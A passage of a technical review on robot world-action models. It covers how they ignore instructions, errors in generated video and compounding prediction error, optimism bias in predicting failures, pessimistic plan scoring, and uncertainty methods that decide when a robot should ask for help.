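The repair also worked on a real robot. In its training recordings, the robot faced three buttons and pressed only the red one. When told to press the green or blue button, OpenWAM and LingBot-VA never succeeded, and InternW0-Δ succeeded in 4 of 10 trials. With the additional loss, all three models succeeded in all 10.

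These are large improvements for brief extra training, and they show that ignoring the instruction isn't inherent to world-action models. LingBot-VA gained much less, though, possibly because it shares some parameters between video and action. On RoboTwin-IF's placement tasks, the share of its runs with a valid grasp fell from 95.2 to 64.4 per cent after the extra training. OpenWAM also lost nearly five points on ordinary LIBERO.

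### Training on more than one task per scene

The most direct remedy is to record several tasks in each scene. Ji and colleagues tried this by training OpenWAM on demonstrations that started from identical scenes but followed different instructions. The success rate in scenes held out of this training rose from 11.1 to 47.8 per cent. But a developer using a public dataset usually can't recreate its scenes to record more tasks.

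Glossop and colleagues' method, CAST, creates the missing alternatives from existing recordings. Suppose a robot turned right into a hallway. From the image, a vision-language model proposes something else the robot could have done, such as turning left towards a door, and translates it into a simple command like "turn left". A separate policy that already follows simple commands generates the movements. CAST then adds the new instruction and movements to the training data, so that the same image is paired with different actions depending on the instruction.

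Let $\ell^c$ be the simple command. Glossop and colleagues show that the information the full instruction adds is at least

$$H(\ell^c \mid o) - H(\ell^c \mid \ell, o)$$

This bound grows when a scene has more varied commands and each instruction clearly implies one of them. It is 2 bits when four commands are equally common and the instructions are unambiguous, and zero when every recording of the scene shows the same behaviour.

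The CAST experiments used policies that only choose actions. On 27 real navigation tasks, adding the counterfactual data to training raised the success rate by 27 points, roughly doubling it. It also doubled success at picking up and placing objects when other objects were present. When there was only one plausible thing to do, models trained with and without this data performed similarly, as the shortcut explanation predicts.

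Human judges rated only about 70 per cent of the generated counterfactual labels as correct, and many of the incorrect ones described paths that would probably end in a collision. CAST also depends on the commands that the simpler policy can already follow. The navigation version had six such commands, including turning, going forward and stopping, so it can teach new uses of those movements but not a new kind of movement.

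Fang and colleagues proposed a remedy that needs no new labels. It compares the action $a_{\text{text}}$ that a model chooses with the instruction to the action $a_{\text{scene}}$ chosen from the scene alone, and exaggerates the difference:

$$a = a_{\text{scene}} + \omega\,(a_{\text{text}} - a_{\text{scene}})$$

π0.5's success rate on LIBERO-CF rose from 13.2 to 21.7 per cent when $\omega$ was set to 1.5 and a separately trained model supplied the scene-only action. This gain is modest compared with the one from labelled targets. The method exaggerates the difference the words make to the action, so it can't help when they make none. Fang and colleagues note that it also can't supply a skill the robot lacks.

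### What the held-out tests cover

Ji and colleagues' location labels covered 46 of the 50 LIBERO-CF tasks, so most of the headline improvement is on instructions whose targets were marked in the labels the model had been given. Three of the four missing tasks were in CF-Long, so the labels must have covered at least 14 of the 15 CF-OOD tasks. OpenWAM's improvement on that group, from 0.4 to 68.3 per cent, is therefore not evidence of how it handles unfamiliar objects. The RoboTwin-IF results are not evidence of this either, because the labels there covered both instructions in every scene.

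To test generalisation, they trained the models again without any location labels from 7 of the 24 LIBERO-CF scenes. These are the rates for the requested task:

| Test condition | OpenWAM | InternW0-Δ | LingBot-VA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled task and starting position | 61.5% | 71.8% | 26.5% |
| Labelled task, new starting position | 66.9% | 79.1% | 32.0% |
| Scene or task without labels | 49.6% | 67.7% | 27.4% |

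The models appear to do better from new positions than from labelled ones mostly because the groups contain different mixes of tasks. After Ji and colleagues adjusted for the mix, OpenWAM's first two figures were 67.1 and 66.1 per cent. The drop in the third row is more important. OpenWAM also went back to the original training task in 32.0 per cent of those runs, compared with 4.8 per cent from new positions in labelled scenes. The third row covers only 14 tasks, so the 95 per cent interval for OpenWAM's adjusted rate is wide, from 31 to 68 per cent.

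Every task in that row involved a kind of change that the labels covered in another scene, such as putting a different object on the same plate. Ji and colleagues set aside the few tasks with an unlabelled kind of change and make no claim about them. They suggest that some objects in the held-out scenes may have been missing from the labels, but don't report results for those objects separately. The tests therefore show that the repair can carry over to new scenes, but not whether it works for new concepts or tasks.

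A small real-robot test by Fang and colleagues does include new objects, although its model, π0.5, only chooses actions. The robot had no demonstrations with a cube or a basketball during fine-tuning, but it still succeeded in 5 of 10 trials with the cube and 6 of 10 with the basketball, presumably because of its earlier training. In four of the five failures with the cube, the scene prior led the robot to do the familiar task instead, even though it could handle the cube.

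There is less evidence on how models that predict video handle unseen instructions. *SG-WAM* (2026) presents two examples in which an ordinary world-action model predicts the wrong outcome, such as a bottle placed on the stove instead of in the microwave. A version that receives guidance linking the text to the image predicts both outcomes correctly. These two selected examples illustrate a possible remedy, but they don't establish how often it works.

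### Instructions about how to move

The shortcut also affects instructions about how to carry out a task, such as "grasp the carrot by its green end" rather than just "put the carrot on the plate." Most robot datasets label each recording with one sentence, which stays the same while the arm reaches, grips, lifts and lowers. The robot can identify the task from the sentence and each movement from the changing images, so it gets little practice in adjusting its movements to words.

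Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, tested this with five models that choose actions and do not predict the future. They collected failed attempts and had a language model write a correction for each one. Then they reran the attempt with the correction, with a reversed correction that gave the opposite advice, or with no correction and a new random seed. These are the pooled results for the three general-purpose models:

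| Second attempt | Failures recovered |
|---|---|
| New random seed, no correction | 28.2% |
| Correction | 12.8% |
| Reversed correction | 11.8% |

The comparison in the first row isn't entirely fair, because the corrected attempts kept the random seed that had already failed. The attempts in the other two rows used the same seed and differed only in the advice, yet good advice helped barely more than the opposite advice. Errors in the corrections probably don't explain this, since 44 of the 50 corrections the researchers checked matched the actual failure.

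Park and colleagues then added 272,662 sentences to the training data, each describing how the robot moved during one part of a recording, but kept the demonstrations the same. After this training, the robots moved in the direction given by a correction in about 84 per cent of cases, compared with about 53 per cent after training on the original sentences, where chance is 50 per cent. But following the direction did not consistently help them finish the task.

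The improvement also didn't extend to other kinds of guidance. In a new benchmark, SIMPLER-IN, the crucial detail appears only in the text. In one task, an invisible barrier blocks one side of a carrot, and the instruction specifies which side is open. Every time a robot reached the carrot, it had passed over the barrier. The other two tasks require the robot to grasp a particular end of the carrot or place a spoon on a particular half of a towel. When the retrained robots succeeded at the basic task, they followed these details 35 and 44 per cent of the time, no better than chance.

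The added sentences mostly described directions of motion and rarely mentioned which side to approach from or which part of an object to hold. A developer who wants a robot to follow instructions about approach or grip probably has to include them in training, which is difficult when users can ask for things nobody thought to label.

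## From the instruction to a predicted future to an action

A robot can read a request correctly and predict the right task but still fail because the prediction is wrong in a small detail that the movement depends on. Suppose the owner asks the robot to put a cup on the shelf, and the model generates a video of a gripper doing so. The robot then has to turn that video into movements that work on the actual cup. Researchers rarely test this step. In *Do World Models Make Better Robots?*, Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues (2026) catalogued 160 benchmarks for robots and world models and found only four that turn a prediction into executed actions.

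### Recorded and generated futures

When a video model and an inverse-dynamics model work in sequence, either one can cause a failure. Zhao and colleagues separated these two causes by keeping the inverse-dynamics model fixed and changing only the video it received.

They first trained an inverse-dynamics model, AoE, on 9,637 hours of recordings, mostly of robots. AoE takes two frames and describes the arm's motion from the camera's viewpoint: where the gripper starts and ends in the image, how its depth and orientation change, and whether it opens or closes. A fixed geometric calculation converts this description into commands for the particular robot. They then froze AoE and gave it either recordings of the test tasks or videos a model had generated from the opening image and the instruction.

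Neither AoE nor the video models had trained on the test tasks. For LIBERO, the training data came from LIBERO-90, a separate collection, with any task that also appears in the test removed. The test covered the four standard parts of LIBERO, with 500 episodes each. For RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots, the researchers split 50 tasks into halves, trained on one half and tested on the other, then swapped them. Some RoboTwin tasks closely resemble tasks in the other half. For example, one half includes stacking two blocks and the other includes stacking three.

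| What AoE or the robot received | LIBERO | RoboTwin, easy | RoboTwin, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded movements, replayed without AoE | 72.3% | 66.7% | 70.0% |
| Recorded video | 57.0% | 65.3% | 60.7% |
| Video generated by Cosmos | 0.4% | 1.6% | 1.1% |
| Video generated by WAN2.2 | 0.3% | 1.9% | 1.3% |

With recorded video, AoE achieves about four-fifths of the original movements' success rate on LIBERO, but it almost never succeeds with generated video. Even if a starting state counts as a success when any of 50 attempts works, the success rate for Cosmos rises to only 5.9 per cent. That rate would be about 16 per cent if every attempt had the same small, independent chance of working, so the successes must cluster in a few easy starting states.

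The main problem is the generated video rather than AoE. On 300 episodes where the recorded movements work and the gripper stays in view, AoE succeeded 93.7 per cent of the time with recorded video and 2.0 per cent with generated video. A separate, geometry-based method of recovering the motion succeeded 92.0 and 3.0 per cent of the time, respectively.

### A few pixels around the gripper

Most of the generated videos look fine. Zhao and colleagues showed three raters 200 videos from each source, together with the instruction, and asked whether each video was plausible and whether the task appeared to be complete. By majority vote, 77.0 per cent of the Cosmos videos were plausible and 67.5 per cent (135 videos) appeared to complete the task. When the robot executed the Cosmos videos, only one (0.5 per cent) worked, and it was one of those 135.

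This also limits how much of the failure could come from misread instructions. The raters knew the instruction, and in two-thirds of the videos they saw the requested task being done. Those videos went wrong in rendering the gripper and its contact with the object. Both video models drew flat-looking grippers with impossible finger positions, while using much of their capacity on backgrounds that don't affect the task.

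Two experiments on short clips confirm how much this region matters. In the first, the researchers shifted the area where the gripper meets the object by four pixels in recorded video. Success fell from 75.5 to 23.0 per cent, though raters still found 86.0 per cent of the clips plausible. An edit of the same size to the background reduced success only to 72.5 per cent. In the second, they pasted correct regions into generated video. Correcting the background raised success from 1.5 to 3.0 per cent, while correcting the gripper raised it to 18.5 per cent and correcting the area of contact raised it to 32.0 per cent.

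An ordinary video loss treats all these pixels much alike. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a loss, VITA, that measures errors by their effect on the recovered movement. In simplified form, with $I$ for the frozen inverse-dynamics model, $\hat{o}_{t+1}$ for the generated frame, $o_{t+1}$ for the recorded one and $a_t$ for the movement that really happened,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{VITA}} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert I(o_t,\hat{o}_{t+1}) - I(o_t,o_{t+1}) \big\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert I(o_t,\hat{o}_{t+1}) - a_t \big\rVert^2$$

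A wrongly coloured wall barely changes what $I$ recovers, so it costs almost nothing. A misplaced fingertip changes it a lot.

With this loss, success on the unseen LIBERO tasks rose to 47.0 per cent for WAN2.2 and 51.7 per cent for Cosmos, compared with 57.0 per cent for recorded video. On hard RoboTwin scenes, WAN2.2 reached 40.4 per cent and Cosmos 36.4 per cent. The gain held up when other inverse-dynamics models replaced AoE, which suggests that the generated videos had not simply adapted to the quirks of AoE, the model used in both training and testing. On LIBERO-Plus, which keeps LIBERO's tasks but changes the scenes and instructions, success rose from 1.8 to 26.8 per cent with one of these other models and from 0.9 to 30.8 per cent with another.

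This big improvement suggests that the video models had learned far more about the unseen tasks than their first results showed. World-action models gained less. FastWAM, which produces its own actions, rose from 11.2 to 23.6 per cent on the unseen tasks. All these tests used the benchmarks' own instructions, so unusual wording or a strong scene prior would cause more failures.

### Predictions compared with real robots

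A world model in the narrow sense has a harder task than these video models because it must also predict what happens when movements fail. *WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this by recording real executions and having models predict them from the opening image and the exact sequence of movements. The models received no instruction, so their errors come from prediction alone.

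The benchmark has 335 episodes of four tasks: picking fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and pulling drawers. The episodes performed by people, either directly or by controlling a robot, last about two minutes each and contain several attempts, of which roughly 40 per cent fail. In one example, the real gripper closes beside a piece of fruit and misses it, but in the prediction the gripper lifts the fruit. Anyone who relied on that prediction would choose a movement that fails.

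Two of the benchmark's measures are especially useful here. The outcome score is the share of written criteria that the prediction meets at the end of each attempt, such as whether the gripper holds the cup. The alignment score measures how closely the arm and the objects follow their real paths. Both run from 0 to 100. These are the results on AgiBot G2, the robot for which the researchers collected special training data:

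| Model | Outcome, first 30 seconds | Outcome, whole episode | Alignment, first 30 seconds | Alignment, whole episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 72.5 | 60.3 | 81.4 | 73.5 |
| IRASim | 55.6 | 42.1 | 54.0 | 37.6 |
| DreamDojo | 53.3 | 38.0 | 54.0 | 18.1 |
| Cosmos 3 | 53.1 | 33.4 | 67.4 | 25.3 |
| Ctrl-World | 51.2 | 38.3 | 57.1 | 29.4 |

The models predict the arm much better than the objects it handles. Over the first 30 seconds, Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 for alignment on the arm and 45.4 on the object, and IRASim scored 78.8 and 29.1. Every model showed this gap on every robot. This makes sense, since the movement commands nearly determine where the arm goes, but whether an object moves with it depends on friction, grip and contact. In one case, the predicted arm followed the real one closely but left open a drawer that the real arm had closed.

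All the models also got worse over time. GE-Sim 2.0's combined score, which also includes image quality around the interaction, fell from 86.1 over the first 10 seconds to 63.4 over 120 seconds, and the other four ended between 26.7 and 35.1. Early scores did not reliably predict later ones, since Cosmos 3 was second-best for the first minute and then fell behind IRASim. GE-Sim 2.0's lead may be partly due to its training on a closely related robot, because it led by much less on YAM, a different robot.

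### How small errors build up

Some of this decay is what simple probability would predict. If each step of a rollout has an independent chance $p$ of a serious error, the chance that $H$ steps contain none is

$$(1-p)^H, \qquad \text{for example} \qquad 0.99^{32} \approx 0.72$$

A model that is right on 99 per cent of steps produces an error-free 32-step rollout only about 72 per cent of the time. This falls to 37 per cent at 100 steps and below 1 per cent at 500. For 90 per cent of 100-step rollouts to be error-free, the error rate per step has to be about 0.1 per cent.

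In practice, a world model's errors are not independent. Some are harmless, like a cup drawn slightly too dark. Others make the next error more likely, because the model has to continue from a scene that could never have occurred in its training data. If the model predicts that a gripper picked up fruit when the real one missed it, every later frame starts from the wrong situation.

The simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning, bounds what such errors do to an agent's estimate of its reward. Take a real environment and a model with the same states and actions, and rewards between 0 and 1. Suppose the model's expected reward at any step is off by at most $\epsilon_R$, and its probabilities for the next state differ from the real ones by at most $\epsilon_T$ in total, so that at most $\epsilon_T/2$ of the probability is in the wrong place. Let $V$ be the total reward that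 a policy can expect in the real environment and $\hat{V}$ the total that the model predicts. Rewards $t$ steps ahead count $\gamma^t$ as much as immediate ones. Then, as Lobel and Parr (2024) state in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*,

$$|V - \hat{V}| \;\le\; \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is roughly the number of future steps that matter. It is squared in the second term, so *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the loss as growing quadratically with the horizon. Doubling the horizon gives the model twice as many chances to make a mistake, and each early mistake can affect about twice as much future reward.

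For long horizons the classic bound is too pessimistic, because it counts the same misplaced probability more than once. Lobel and Parr replace it with

$$|V - \hat{V}| \;\le\; \frac{(1-\gamma)\,\epsilon_R + \tfrac{1}{2}\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{(1-\gamma)\left(1-\gamma+\tfrac{1}{2}\gamma\,\epsilon_T\right)}$$

and construct an example that reaches this limit exactly, so no better bound is possible under the same assumptions. Suppose the rewards are perfect and 1 per cent of the probability is misplaced at each step:

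| Effective horizon | Largest possible reward | Classic bound on the error | Exact bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 100 steps | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |

The estimate can be off by 8 per cent of the largest possible reward at 10 steps, and by half of it at 100 steps. These are worst cases, and most errors affect the estimate less.

A version for a fixed number of steps shows which errors count. As given in *Model-based RL as a Minimalist Approach to Horizon-Free and Second-Order Bounds* (2024), and with $M$ for the real environment and $M_\theta$ for the model,

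$$V - \hat{V} \;\le\; \sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d_h}\Big|\, \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim M}\hat{V}_{h+1}(s') - \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim M_\theta}\hat{V}_{h+1}(s') \Big|$$

Here $d_h$ describes the states and actions that the policy reaches at step $h$. An error matters only if it occurs at a state and action the policy reaches and changes the reward the model predicts afterwards. This fits the pixel experiments, where shifting the background had almost no effect on task performance but shifting the point of contact ruined it.

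It also explains why a low average error on familiar instructions is a weak guarantee for new ones. A new request can send the robot into states where the model has little data and larger errors. If the model misreads a manual and treats a fleeing mage as a chasing one, its predictions for that mage are likely to be wrong from the first step, and a short horizon will not correct them.

### Predicting success when the action should fail

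Errors do less harm when they are as likely to be pessimistic as optimistic. In current models they lean heavily towards optimism. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MiraBench*, define optimism bias as the probability that a model predicts success for an action that really leads to failure:

$$\mathrm{OB} = P(\text{predicted success} \mid \text{action leads to failure})$$

To measure it, they altered successful robot movements in ways that should cause failure, such as gripping too weakly, letting go early or overshooting the object. Half of the 12 model configurations received the altered movements directly. The other half received a sentence describing the failure, so their results also depended on how well they handled language. Vision-language models judged the predicted videos and agreed with human judges more than 85 per cent of the time on a held-out sample.

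| Model | Input | Ordinary tasks completed | Failures predicted as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo 2B | Movements | 14.0% | 48.7% |
| DreamDojo 2B, after training on GR-1 robot data | Movements | 92.0% | 23.1% |
| DreamDojo 14B, after the same training | Movements | 92.0% | 12.8% |
| Kling 3.0 Omni | Text | 100.0% | 35.9% |
| Happy Horse | Text | 96.0% | 56.4% |
| WAN 2.1 | Text | 58.0% | 87.2% |

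The median of the 12 configurations preserved only about a third of the failures. Kling completed every ordinary task but usually showed a success when the text described a failure. Yang and colleagues blame training data made up mostly of successful demonstrations. Their explanation resembles the scene prior, in that the opening image suggests success too strongly for the action or sentence to outweigh it. DreamDojo's results support this, because extra training on robot data made it much better at ordinary tasks but worse at predicting failures.

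The exact ranking deserves less weight. The scores look like fractions of 39 or 40 test cases, so a gap of a few points means little. WAN 2.1's high score may partly reflect its trouble depicting success at all, since it completed only 58 per cent of the ordinary tasks. The original DreamDojo completed even fewer and still counted as optimistic in half of the failure cases, so the measure probably also labels models optimistic when their predictions don't change with the action. A smaller human study in the same work doesn't help settle the ranking, because it gives Happy Horse's bias as 35.7 per cent in a table and 62.1 per cent in the text.

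Some models also output a number predicting how well a plan will turn out. *World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) checked these numbers for Cosmos Policy, a world-action model, on 484 altered action sequences that had failed when executed in LIBERO-Goal. The model gave 79 per cent of them a value above 0.5. The average was 0.601 for the failures and 0.603 for the successful sequences they were made from, so a planner could not rely on these values to tell the two apart.

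### Why choosing the best plan makes it worse

A world model is most useful when an agent uses it to predict the outcomes of several plans and executes the one with the highest predicted value, as the Tiresias agent does. But the model has often overestimated that plan's value.

Lobel and Parr show how this enters the bound. Let $\pi^\star$ be the policy that is really best and $\hat{\pi}$ the one that is best according to the model. The reward lost by acting on the model is

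$$V^{\pi^\star} - V^{\hat{\pi}} \;\le\; \big|V^{\pi^\star} - \hat{V}^{\pi^\star}\big| + \big|\hat{V}^{\hat{\pi}} - V^{\hat{\pi}}\big|$$

The model can undervalue the best policy and overvalue the one it recommends, so the worst-case loss is twice the error for a single policy.

Selection causes trouble even if the predictions are right on average. Suppose plan $i$ has true value $v_i$ and the model predicts $\hat{v}_i = v_i + \sigma z_i$, where $\sigma$ is the typical size of the error and the $z_i$ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. If all $N$ plans are equally good, the winner is simply the plan with the luckiest error, and its value is overestimated on average by

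$$\sigma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(z_1,\dots,z_N)\big] \approx 1.5\,\sigma \text{ for } N=10, \qquad 2.5\,\sigma \text{ for } N=100$$

When the plans are equally good, choosing among them does no harm, but the inflated prediction can, because a robot that acts only when it expects to succeed will act too often. When the plans differ in quality and the prediction errors are similar for all of them, choosing the plan with the best predicted outcome still helps on average, although the result will tend to be worse than predicted.

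The main danger arises when the model is less accurate about some plans than others. Suppose a robot has ten familiar ways to carry a cup, each truly worth 0.8, which the model scores with a typical error of 0.05. It also has ten unfamiliar ways, each truly worth 0.5, which the model scores with a typical error of 0.3. On average, the highest score is about 0.88 among the familiar plans and 0.96 among the unfamiliar ones. The robot will choose an unfamiliar plan roughly two times in three, and more often if there are more candidates of both kinds.

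Optimism bias adds to the problem because it can make a bad plan look good even without a chance error. Generating more plans may help little. With Cosmos, at least one of 50 attempts worked for 5.9 per cent of starting states, but a robot would have to know which one to execute, and whether an attempt appears to succeed is almost no guide to whether it would. In a test on RoboCasa, a simulated household benchmark, Xu and colleagues found no statistically established benefit from generating several plans and executing the one with the highest predicted value.

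### Pessimism, failure data and replanning

One remedy is to score plans pessimistically. A common method trains several models and lowers a plan's score when they disagree about it:

$$\text{score}_i = \bar{v}_i - k\,\hat{\sigma}_i$$

where $\bar{v}_i$ is the average prediction, $\hat{\sigma}_i$ is the disagreement and $k$ sets the degree of caution. In the cup example, if the disagreement matches the true error and $k$ is 2, the best familiar plan drops from 0.88 to 0.78 and the best unfamiliar one from 0.96 to 0.36. The robot now chooses a familiar plan.

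This works only if the models' predictions differ where they are wrong. Models trained on the same successful demonstrations may all predict the same imaginary success. Pessimism is also a particular problem for new instructions, because a plan for a new task is bound to look unfamiliar. An overly cautious robot may refuse clear, feasible requests, and those refusals count as failures too.

Xu and colleagues show that lower scores are not necessarily better. On LIBERO-10, a set of longer tasks, Cosmos Policy gave high values to only 2.5 per cent of failures, but it also gave low values to 99.7 per cent of successes. Its values therefore did not distinguish successes from failures.

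Their own remedy was to show the model what failure looks like. They took successful demonstrations, altered the movements from some point onwards, and executed each altered version to find out what happened. They then trained Cosmos Policy further on 242 failures and 580 successes produced this way, along with its original data. On LIBERO-Goal the main model changed as follows:

| Measure | Released model | After the added training |
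|---|---|---|
| Failures valued above 0.5 | 79.1% | 30.2% |
| Average value of failing actions | 0.601 | 0.300 |
| Average value of successful actions | 0.603 | 0.582 |
| Successes valued at 0.5 or below | 30.5% | 38.0% |
| Chance that a success outranks a failure | 50% | 74% |

The values of failing actions fell by half, while those of successful actions hardly changed, so the model had learned to tell them apart rather than just lower all its values. Pairing failures with successes from the same starting point seems to matter. In a shorter comparison with equal numbers of failures, ordinary failures collected from the robot's policy produced a gap of only 0.014 between the average values of successful and failing actions, compared with 0.124 for the altered demonstrations. The method resembles counterfactual instructions, but it varies the movement instead of the request.

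The repair also helped on a real robot arm. Across two tests, the model's predictions for failing movements looked more like the successful outcome in 10 of 30 cases, down from 27. But the table shows the best of four training runs, and the other three left 38 to 43 per cent of failures overvalued. Most of the test demonstrations had also appeared in the model's original training data. The added training made almost no difference on LIBERO-10. Better predictions did not make the robot better at its tasks either. Its success rate on LIBERO-Goal fell from 98.4 to 94.8 per cent, though further training on the official data alone also lowered it, to 96.4 per cent.

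Replanning deals with accumulated error more directly. The robot executes only the first part of a plan, takes a new camera image and predicts again from there. Errors still occur at the same rate, but they no longer carry over past the next image. Suppose that each step has a 1 per cent chance of an error and that every prediction after the first error is wrong until a new image arrives. Over 32 steps, a robot that plans once relies on 4.8 wrong predictions on average. If it replans every 8 steps, the average is 1.4.

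Duan and colleagues' results suggest that frequent replanning should help real models, since all five they tested were much more accurate over the first 30 seconds than over whole episodes. Measuring how much it helps would require running the same model with and without replanning. Frequent replanning may also be too slow for some systems. NEO's model, for example, needs about 12 seconds to compute five seconds of video. Fresh images also can't make up for a skill or prediction that was poor to begin with. FastWAM replans as it goes, but before the VITA loss was added it completed only 11.2 per cent of the unseen LIBERO tasks.

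A new image does not correct a misread instruction either. If the robot takes "left" to mean "right", it will see that the mustard bottle is not yet on the right, and each new plan will move the bottle closer to the wrong side of the box.

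## Catching a misunderstood instruction before the agent acts

Replanning won't fix a misread instruction, so something has to catch the misreading before the robot moves. The system can detect its own uncertainty about what the person wants and ask for clarification, or a person can look at the predicted plan and reject it. Both checks are meant to raise $c$, the share of misunderstandings caught before they do harm.

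### Requests that should stop the robot

The easiest case to test is a request that doesn't fit the scene, such as one for a cup that isn't there. In *RoboTrustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave seven video models images from real robot recordings along with written requests. Of the 1,207 requests, 228 mention an absent object, misdescribe an object, or ask for something physically impossible. Three people rated every video for a sample of 180 requests, and the researchers rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1. If a model leaves the scene unchanged after an impossible request, its score for completing the task should be close to 0.

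| Video model | Task completion, ordinary requests | Task completion, false or impossible requests |
|---|---|---|
| Kling 2.6 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Veo 3.1 Fast | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Cosmos-Predict2.5 14B | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Cosmos-Predict2.5 2B | 0.75 | 0.48 |
| LingBot-World | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Wan 2.2 | 0.68 | 0.38 |

These are average ratings, not success rates, and the sample seems to include only ten ordinary requests, so small differences mean little. Still, no model scored near 0. In one example, Cosmos 14B and Kling each added the white cup that the request mentioned and then moved it. Kling was best at ordinary requests and also scored highest on impossible ones. When the request was to damage something in the room, nine of Kling's ten videos got the lowest possible safety score.

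If an instruction mentions a white cup and there isn't one, a video generator can't report the problem. Another component has to, and it needs some measure of uncertainty to do so.

### Doubt about the words and doubt about the physics

If there are two cups on the table and the owner asks for "the cup", the system should be unsure which one the owner means. If the owner asks for a full glass on a wobbly tray, the request is clear, but the glass may or may not tip over. With $m$ for a possible meaning of the request, the prediction combines both kinds of doubt:

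$$P(\text{future} \mid o, \ell) = \sum_m P(m \mid o, \ell)\; P(\text{future} \mid o, m)$$

Asking the owner a question can settle the first factor on the right, which covers what the words mean, but not the second, which covers the physics.

Disagreement among several models, which cautious planners use to lower a plan's score, could also trigger a question. Suppose $K$ models predict some quantity $y$, such as where a bottle will end up, and $\bar{y}$ is their average prediction. Then

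$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_k (\hat{y}_k - y)^2 = (\bar{y} - y)^2 + \frac{1}{K}\sum_k (\hat{y}_k - \bar{y})^2$$

The left side is the models' average squared error. The last term is their disagreement, which is the only part the robot can calculate without knowing the answer. Say the bottle belongs 10 cm to the right of a box. If two models place it there and three place it 10 cm to the left, the disagreement is 96 and the robot has a good reason to ask. If all five place it 10 cm to the left, the disagreement is zero and the average squared error is at its largest, 400.

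Shared mistakes like this are plausible. FLUX's language component, for example, tended to reverse relations such as left and right, and copies trained on the same data could easily do the same. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, found a similar problem when they used a language model to choose a robot's next step. They asked it 20 times per scene, varying the examples in the prompt, and in some scenes it never chose the correct step. The method also took 20 times as long to run. Mei, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *World Models That Know When They Don't Know*, consider this kind of repetition generally intractable for video models with billions of parameters.

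### Confidence in a predicted video

Mei and colleagues' cheaper alternative is to attach a small network to a single video model. For each small piece of the predicted video, this network estimates the probability $q$ that the prediction error is below a chosen threshold. Let $y$ be 1 if the piece turns out to be accurate and 0 if not. The training loss is the Brier score, $(q-y)^2$. If the true probability of an accurate piece is $p$, the expected loss is

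$$\mathbb{E}\,(q-y)^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

This is smallest when $q = p$, so the network does best by reporting the true probability. If it succeeds, its estimates are calibrated, meaning that about 80 per cent of the pieces it rates at 80 per cent confidence are accurate.

Calibration alone doesn't make the estimates useful for catching mistakes. If 80 per cent of pieces are accurate, a network that assigns every piece 80 per cent confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates don't separate accurate pieces from inaccurate ones. Mei and colleagues therefore also checked whether confidence falls as error grows. For two versions of the method it did, but fairly weakly, with correlations of −0.37 and −0.17. A third version showed the expected pattern only after they restricted the range of errors. The individual examples look better. When the model wrongly showed a carrot in the gripper,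 for instance, the network marked that part of the video as uncertain.

They also ran 50 trials on a real robot in unfamiliar conditions, ten each with new backgrounds, lighting, clutter, target objects and gripper appearance. They report that the estimates stayed calibrated, although the theoretical guarantee covers only the training distribution.

None of these trials tested unfamiliar wording, because the video model was given robot movements and predicted their results. The method measures uncertainty about the physics. If a robot takes "the green cup" to mean the red one, the predicted video of it lifting the red cup may be accurate in every detail, with nothing for the network to mark as uncertain.

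### When to ask

Ren and colleagues address uncertainty about what an instruction means. Their method, KnowNo, uses a language model that chooses actions without predicting their outcomes, so it provides evidence about world models only by analogy. For a request such as "place the bowl in the microwave", the language model writes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The language model then assigns each option $y$ a confidence $f(x)_y$, where $x$ describes the scene and the request.

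These confidences may be far off, so Ren and colleagues adjust for that with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses a calibration set of $N$ cases with known correct answers $y_i$. Each case gets a score that is high if the language model had little confidence in the right answer:

$$\kappa_i = 1 - f(x_i)_{y_i}$$

Let $\alpha$ be the error rate the developer will accept. The threshold $\hat{q}$ is the $k$-th smallest score, with $k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$. In a new case, the system keeps every option that is confident enough:

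$$C(x) = \{\, y : f(x)_y \ge 1 - \hat{q} \,\}, \qquad P\big(y_{\text{new}} \in C(x_{\text{new}})\big) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

If exactly one option remains, the robot acts on it. Otherwise it asks for help.

With 19 calibration cases and an accepted error rate of 10 per cent, $k = 18$. If the 18th smallest score is 0.7, the system keeps all options with a confidence of at least 0.3. If the plastic bowl gets 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.35, both remain and the robot asks which one to use. If the next request is for an apple and one option gets 0.92, the robot goes ahead.

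The guarantee requires the new case and the 19 calibration cases to be exchangeable, which means that any ordering of the 20 is equally likely, so the new case can't differ systematically from the others. Its score is then equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It has an 18 in 20 chance of being among the lowest 18, and whenever it is, the correct option stays in the set. The guarantee doesn't depend on the quality of the language model.

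Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on a mobile robot in an office kitchen, with a target of 85 per cent correct plans. The robot chose a correct plan in 87 per cent of trials and asked for help in 67 per cent. Without help, it chose a correct plan in 62 per cent. Execution failures lowered the success rates to 76 per cent with help and 51 per cent without. In a test without the physical robot, KnowNo used GPT-3.5, a weaker language model, and still chose correct plans 87 per cent of the time, but it needed help more often, in 86 per cent of cases.

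Few people would keep a robot that asks for help with two-thirds of their requests. The rate would probably be lower in normal use, because the researchers deliberately included ambiguous requests and today's language models should need less help.

### Why new kinds of instruction weaken the guarantee

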